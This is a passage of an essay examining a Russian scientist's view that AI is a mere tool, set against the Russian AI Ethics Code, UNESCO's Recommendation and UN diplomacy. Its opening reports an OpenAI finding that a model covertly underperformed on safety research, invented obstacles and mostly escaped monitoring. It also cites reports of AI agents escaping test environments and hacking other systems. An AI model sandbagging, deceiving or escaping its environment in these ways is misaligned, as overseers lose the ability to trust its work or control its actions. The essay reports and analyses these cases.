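
Recent evidence about how AI systems behave is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is a tool. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. After staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks, described either as research on capabilities or as research on safety. The model completed about 16% of the graded items under the first description and about 10% under the second. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

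Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report. It is hard to describe either case as people choosing to use a neutral tool for evil. In the first, the people giving the tasks were trying to make AI safer.

Fedorov knew that AI could go wrong even when nobody misused it. He and Kuleshov opened Skoltech's *Trustworthy AI* conference, probably in 2021, and its programme includes talks on why machine-learning models fail, on hidden attacks against them and on guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn by trial and error. His Skoltech colleague Anna Zhdanova spoke about the danger of trusting technology and the "conditioned reflexes" that come with it, which is close to his point about sat navs. The idea that only human misuse matters comes from his remarks to Tolstukhina,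 but the work he was organising also addressed other risks.

He could also reply that none of this requires the AI to have an "I". In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and 346 people died. Because of faulty sensor data, the flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. Nobody concluded that the software was a subject, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. The same goes for AI that escapes from a test. According to Reuters, the European Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody has suggested prosecuting the agents.

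I find no way around this reply as far as responsibility goes.

But it means he has to give up his claim about threats that do not exist. If a tool without a self can slip out of its operators' control, then the research paragraph 40 called for, into how badly that might end, was worth doing in 2020. Engineers could trace and correct the fault in the Boeing airliners' software, whereas OpenAI has not fully explained its model's behaviour, and a company will struggle to prevent what it doesn't understand, even if it can be held liable for it.

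It remains open whether such systems are subjects. OpenAI found that the drop in performance went along with ethical doubts the model expressed about the tasks. The doubts could be a sign that the model has a conscience, and is therefore a subject. Or the model may have learned from human writing how people act when they object to their work, and training may have strengthened the pattern. Both explanations predict the same scores. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is often useful to predict a machine's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, as people do when they play chess against a computer. An engineer can therefore guard against a model that "wants" to avoid a task and still agree with Fedorov that there is no "I" in the model.

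### After ChatGPT

Fedorov has made no known statement on strong AI or the dangers of AI since the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He may well have made one at a Russian event that left little trace online. The session on AI in education that Bogodvid photographed took place the day after the release, but the caption lists only who was there. His Startup Village biography lists AI ethics among his research interests but does not give his opinions.

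Other Russians involved with the Recommendation did respond to the new systems. *Conference Results on “National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation”* (Pankova, 2023) summarises an October 2023 speech by S.A. Zakharova, an official in the Russian president's office. Zakharova called large generative models a breakthrough that humanity was not fully prepared for. She also saw a risk of "losing man as an entity", which is similar to Fedorov's fear in 2020 that people would become robotized.

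## Russia's ethics code, national technology and international rules

In the same speech Zakharova praised the Russian Code, a voluntary set of ethical rules for AI that Russian companies had begun signing two years earlier. Russian officials say the Code is how the country puts the UNESCO Recommendation into practice. Fedorov had helped draft the Recommendation and had run AI research at Skoltech, one of the Code's first signatories, so one might expect him to have been involved in the Code.

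### Who wrote the Russian Code

Vladimir Putin told Russia's AI community in December 2020 to draw up an ethics code, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said at the signing forum, according to HSE, a Moscow university. The Alliance for AI drafted it. Its members were the bank Sber, the internet companies Yandex and VK, the telecoms company MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and a state investment fund. The Alliance calls the code self-regulation, but the state had ordered it, and the Alliance also credits the support of Putin's administration, the economy ministry and a government research centre.

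The first organisations signed the Alliance for AI's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) on 26 October 2021. Joining is voluntary and the code contains no penalties, but as an incentive, signing "may be taken into account" when a company asks for support. Signatories appoint an ethics officer. The code applies only to civil uses, so it would not cover military drones.

On the day of the signing, Chernyshenko expected more than 100 signatories by the end of the year, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021). The total was about 30 at the next ceremony. It passed 250 by October 2023 and 400 by the summer of 2024, and then 423 organisations joined at a single technology congress. The Alliance for AI's *AI Ethics Code* website gave the total as 1,294 in April 2026. The total is a poor measure of how seriously anyone takes the rules, since it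 can double at one event.

RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021) lists Skoltech among the first organisations to adopt the Code, but there is no known record of Fedorov's own involvement. The Alliance's announcement doesn't mention him. He is not on the commission that oversees the Code, as its website listed it in 2026, although Yuri Lindre of Skoltech belongs to one of its working groups. Nor is he among the contributors to a later publication on the same website by Avakian, Byrdin and colleagues. He may have commented on a draft, but without a record of that, the Code is not evidence of what he thinks.

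### The Code beside the Recommendation

| Point | Russian Code | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | A person or legal entity that Russian law recognises as responsible | A person or an existing legal entity |
| Legal personality for AI | No mention | No |
| Handing over decisions | No transfer of "responsible moral choice" to AI | People may cede control in limited contexts, but not responsibility |
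| Telling users that they face a machine | Encouraged where AI affects their rights or critical areas of their lives | States should ensure that users can easily tell |
| What users can do about it | End the interaction | Refuse it and ask for a human |

Both the Code and the UNESCO Recommendation place responsibility with people and organisations. But the Code lacks the sentence Fedorov cared about most, which rejects legal personality for AI. Its responsibility clause relies on Russian law to determine who can be responsible, so if parliament made robots legal entities, a robot could in theory be the responsible party. However, the heading above the clause says that humans are always responsible. The omission may be innocent, since companies can't decide who is a legal person, but it still leaves the Code weaker on this point than the Recommendation.

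The Code's wording on moral choice is stricter, but it is hard to apply because the Code does not define a "responsible moral choice". For example, a self-driving car may have to brake or swerve faster than any passenger could decide. The Code rules out self-driving cars if the car is making a moral choice, but allows them if the programmers made that choice months earlier. The commission seems to take the second view, as it has published recommendations on this dilemma.

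The Code is looser on disclosure. The commission thinks the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI should not be universal, because it is sometimes unjustified and the use of AI is sometimes obvious. That is reasonable for a spam filter, but a companion chatbot might also fall outside the "critical areas" of life, and human attachment to machines was where Fedorov wanted the clearest border.

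### The clause on strong AI

One of the Code's 23 ethical clauses has the heading "Control of the recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design, and the improved system then makes further improvements. The clause itself is about "universal ('strong')" AI. Under it, signatories should cooperate to identify ways of creating such AI and to prevent the threats it may carry, and its use "should be under the control of the state". "Strong" presumably refers to general abilities and not a mind, since the Alliance for AI's *AI Ethics Code* (2023), an English edition for foreign signatories, replaces the word with "general".

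In 2020 Fedorov complained about high-level committees that discussed strong AI, which he thought was at least 50 years away. Sixteen months later, Russia's biggest technology companies and his own university signed an ethics code with a clause about it. This is not strictly a contradiction, since someone can think a danger is remote and still give it one clause in 23. However, the clause calls for people to start looking for threats that he had said "do not exist".

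The sentence on state control has a gap because it covers only the "use" of a system. A system that improves itself could become dangerous in the laboratory, before anyone uses it.

### Norms first, then standards

When Tolstukhina asked Fedorov in 2020 whether countries should agree on behaviour in cyberspace before turning to the ethics of AI, he replied that ethical norms are "primary" and that people can then translate them into rules of behaviour and regulatory standards. For instance, if states first agree that patients should know when they are talking to a machine, engineers can then specify the notice and inspectors can check for it. If engineers write the specification first, they may end up deciding the ethical question themselves.

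Fedorov said in the same interview that the International Organization for Standardization was already developing AI standards, with Russian participation, while UNESCO's text was still a draft. He also admired *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report by the IEEE, an engineers' association, and considered it the first full technical guide to the ethics of autonomous systems.

Tolstukhina then suggested moving AI ethics into the United Nations talks on information security, where Russia was a key player. That would have suited Moscow, but Fedorov saw some justification for keeping AI ethics separate. He said the two subjects overlap but neither contains the other. A stolen password is a security problem with no AI in it, and a hiring program that marks down women is an ethical problem even if nobody has hacked it. He was willing to accept broader talks on information technology, with AI as one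 part. The UN has since acted roughly in line with his view, launching two bodies for AI alone in 2025, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel.

Since computing power is plentiful, he also wanted people to simulate their millions of scenarios before drawing conclusions. Similarly, under the Code, decisions on AI that matter to society should come with "scientifically verified" forecasts of their social and economic consequences.

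An example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose a health ministry is considering a rule that a clinic's chatbot must tell patients that it is a machine. The chatbot has 100,000 patients a year and gives 2% of them wrong advice. Patients who believe they are talking to a nurse follow the wrong advice half the time, so 1,000 people come to harm. Patients who know it is a machine are warier and follow it only a quarter of the time. But the notice puts some patients off altogether, and 5% of those have something serious that now goes untreated. If d is the share of patients who are put off, then with the rule

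patients harmed = 500(1 − d) + 5,000d

If the notice puts off 5% of patients, 725 people come to harm, and the rule helps. If it puts off 15%, the figure is 1,175, and the rule makes things worse. The break-even point is about 11%. The ministry therefore needs to find out what share of patients the notice puts off, which it can do by showing the notice to half of them for a month. Fedorov is right that a committee arguing from intuition might never have noticed that the answer depended on this number. But running a million scenarios won't help if the 2% or the 5% is a bad guess.

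Suppose the trial finds that the notice puts off 15%. One official wants to scrap the rule because it harms 175 more people a year, while another wants to keep it because patients have a right to know who is advising them. Both accept the model and the data, so more simulation can't settle their disagreement. Nor can it settle whether Fedorov is right to insist on a clear border between people and machines, a position for which he cited no model.

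### Overtaking without catching up

In the interview Fedorov also said that Russia's strategy in technology should be to "overtake without catching up". He said that whenever Russia tried to catch up with the West or the East, it lost and its imitations were laughable, but that it had tremendous success when it stepped back and combined Asian and Western approaches "without blindly copying them".

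Walter Ulbricht used the same slogan for East Germany, which neither caught up with the West nor overtook it. But Fedorov's version rests on a sensible economic idea. He wanted Russia to start with problems that are unusually important there, such as managing an enormous territory, extracting resources and running continuous production, as in oil refineries. This would be a much better bet than competing with Google at search, because Russian companies would have the customers and data at home and could later sell abroad whatever worked.

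The historical claim is weaker, because he gave no examples and some Soviet imitations worked very well. The Gorky car factory began in the 1930s by building Ford models under licence, and the first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed an American design that spies had obtained.

His strategy also depends on skilled people. Fedorov called Russia a "donor" of talent to foreign companies and gave Sergey Brin, the co-founder of Google, as an example. Brin left the Soviet Union as a small child, however, so he was not a programmer who left for a better job. Fedorov thought Moscow was comparable to San Francisco in the number and quality of its AI projects, but he worried about the regions, which lacked money, education and infrastructure. All three of the country's largest supercomputers were in Moscow.

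The problem he described got much worse after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In December, the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists had left and were working abroad. Fedorov had said that Yandex could have dominated Google "given the right circumstances". In 2024, Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept several ventures abroad, including one in AI computing.

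### The 2025 paper

In October 2025, Fedorov and colleagues published a paper on scientific heritage. They ask whether reviving the ideas of earlier Russian scientists can help a research institute plan its development and speed up technological progress in the country. Although its title includes the words "intellectual capital", the paper does not cover how many AI specialists Russia has or how to keep them.

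Their evidence is a single case, the "Scientific Heritage" project at their own institute. The institute worked with a library of the Academy of Sciences to put on lectures and exhibitions and digitise old manuscripts. They also draw on work by three of the institute's scientists and on theories of management. They have no dataset and no comparison with an institute that lacked such a project. The four figures are a chart of Russian economic growth from 1885 to 2019 (taken from a 2021 book), a diagram of the project's three levels, a pattern puzzle and pictures from the archive. They report that the project achieved its aims, but this is weak evidence because they run the institute or work there and measured no outcome.

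The paper discusses Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet pioneer of pattern recognition, whose 1967 book included puzzles in which a person sees two groups of pictures and has to work out the rule that separates them. In the paper's example, the solver has to notice which way spirals turn. Fedorov and his colleagues regard such puzzles as forerunners of the tests needed now that AI can pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. They propose generating new tests from the institute's large collection of Russian sentences labelled for grammar. A model would have to make words agree, for example, or interpret a complicated construction.

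The proposal is practical, and Russian speakers would benefit from better tests in their language. The authors also hope that the Russian tradition will keep the criteria that distinguish human from machine intelligence clear. That seems optimistic, given how quickly the best models improved during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which also tests the ability to find unstated rules.

They also propose making heritage projects part of state science policy, extending them to other institutes of the Academy and using them in the "patriotic education" of young scientists. They restate the slogan of 2020 in more official language, writing that Russia's priority is less to close the existing gap than to get onto a steady path of "outpacing development". They cite the industrialisation of 1929 to 1955 as a model, without discussing the famine and forced labour that went with it.

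Two phrases in the paper seem at odds with what Fedorov said in 2020. It describes a move from automation to "partner" interaction between AI and archives, although he had objected to the word "relationships". It also attributes "institutional subjectivity" to institutes, although he denies that machines have subjectivity. An institute has no inner "I" either, so *subyektnost* must mean something weaker here, such as the ability to set one's own course. The paper has three authors, so neither phrase is necessarily his. It is also the closest he has come to commenting on the dangers of AI since ChatGPT, but it mentions them only in general terms, such as the risk of errors when governments or scientists rely on a model.

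The word "sovereignty" does not appear in the interview. In 2025, Fedorov and colleagues wrote about "technological sovereignty" and included national language resources in it, because large language models need them. This is close to digital sovereignty, a state's ability to run and regulate its digital technology without depending on foreign suppliers or rules. But they don't use that term or mention rejecting foreign rules.

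### Common rules and national technology

Fedorov told Tolstukhina that Russia should go down its own track, "not one that is laid down according to someone else's standards". He ended the interview by saying, "Not pushing back, not isolating, but synthesizing." The two statements are compatible enough, since countries can agree on traffic rules and still build their own cars, and a country that helps write an international standard is not simply following someone else's. By 2025 the balance had shifted toward Russia's own track, and the paper uses some foreign management theory but takes its new ideas mainly from the Russian past.

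The tension between national technology and international rules was managed by changing the Code's wording for foreign readers. In the Russian original, developers should help create a "national school" of AI with national repositories, and attract Russian private investors. The foreign edition calls the school "international", doesn't specify that the investors be Russian, and omits the references to "national priorities".

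Officials have linked the Code to the Recommendation in two ways. At the October 2023 conference in Moscow that Pankova summarises, T.E. Dovgalenko of Russia's UNESCO commission said Russia had used the Code to begin applying the Recommendation even before UNESCO adopted it. Zakharova called the Code a contribution to the Recommendation. Dovgalenko's version fits the dates better, because governments had finished the wording of the Recommendation four months before anyone signed the Code.

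Fedorov moderated a session there and said that AI must remain an object of law. He argued that making it a subject of law would endanger human subjectivity. He added that not all countries and experts agreed, and again suspected corporate interests. He still held his view on AI's legal status almost a year after the release of ChatGPT.

By then, according to another speaker, more than 40 federal agencies had committed themselves to ethical principles for AI. Zakharova announced that certification would follow and that some of it would be compulsory. Russia has since added an advisory council on AI ethics that includes representatives of its traditional religions. Chernyshenko was still quoting the Code's rule on human responsibility in September 2026, when he spoke to young people at a festival (RT, 2026). These are signs of official interest, but they don't show whether any company has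 changed a product. In 2023 UNESCO published a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply the Recommendation. A completed assessment would be better evidence than a list of signatories.

Abroad, Russia has kept working through the UN. In December 2025 its foreign ministry discussed how to "defend Russia's approaches" to AI there, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). On 25 November 2026 the newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* reported that a General Assembly committee had approved a Russian resolution on the two new AI bodies. The resolution makes the UN the place to discuss non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, although few governments would object to these aims in principle. UNESCO's member states had adopted the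 Recommendation by consensus five years earlier. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian resolution, and China, India and Brazil voted for it. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.
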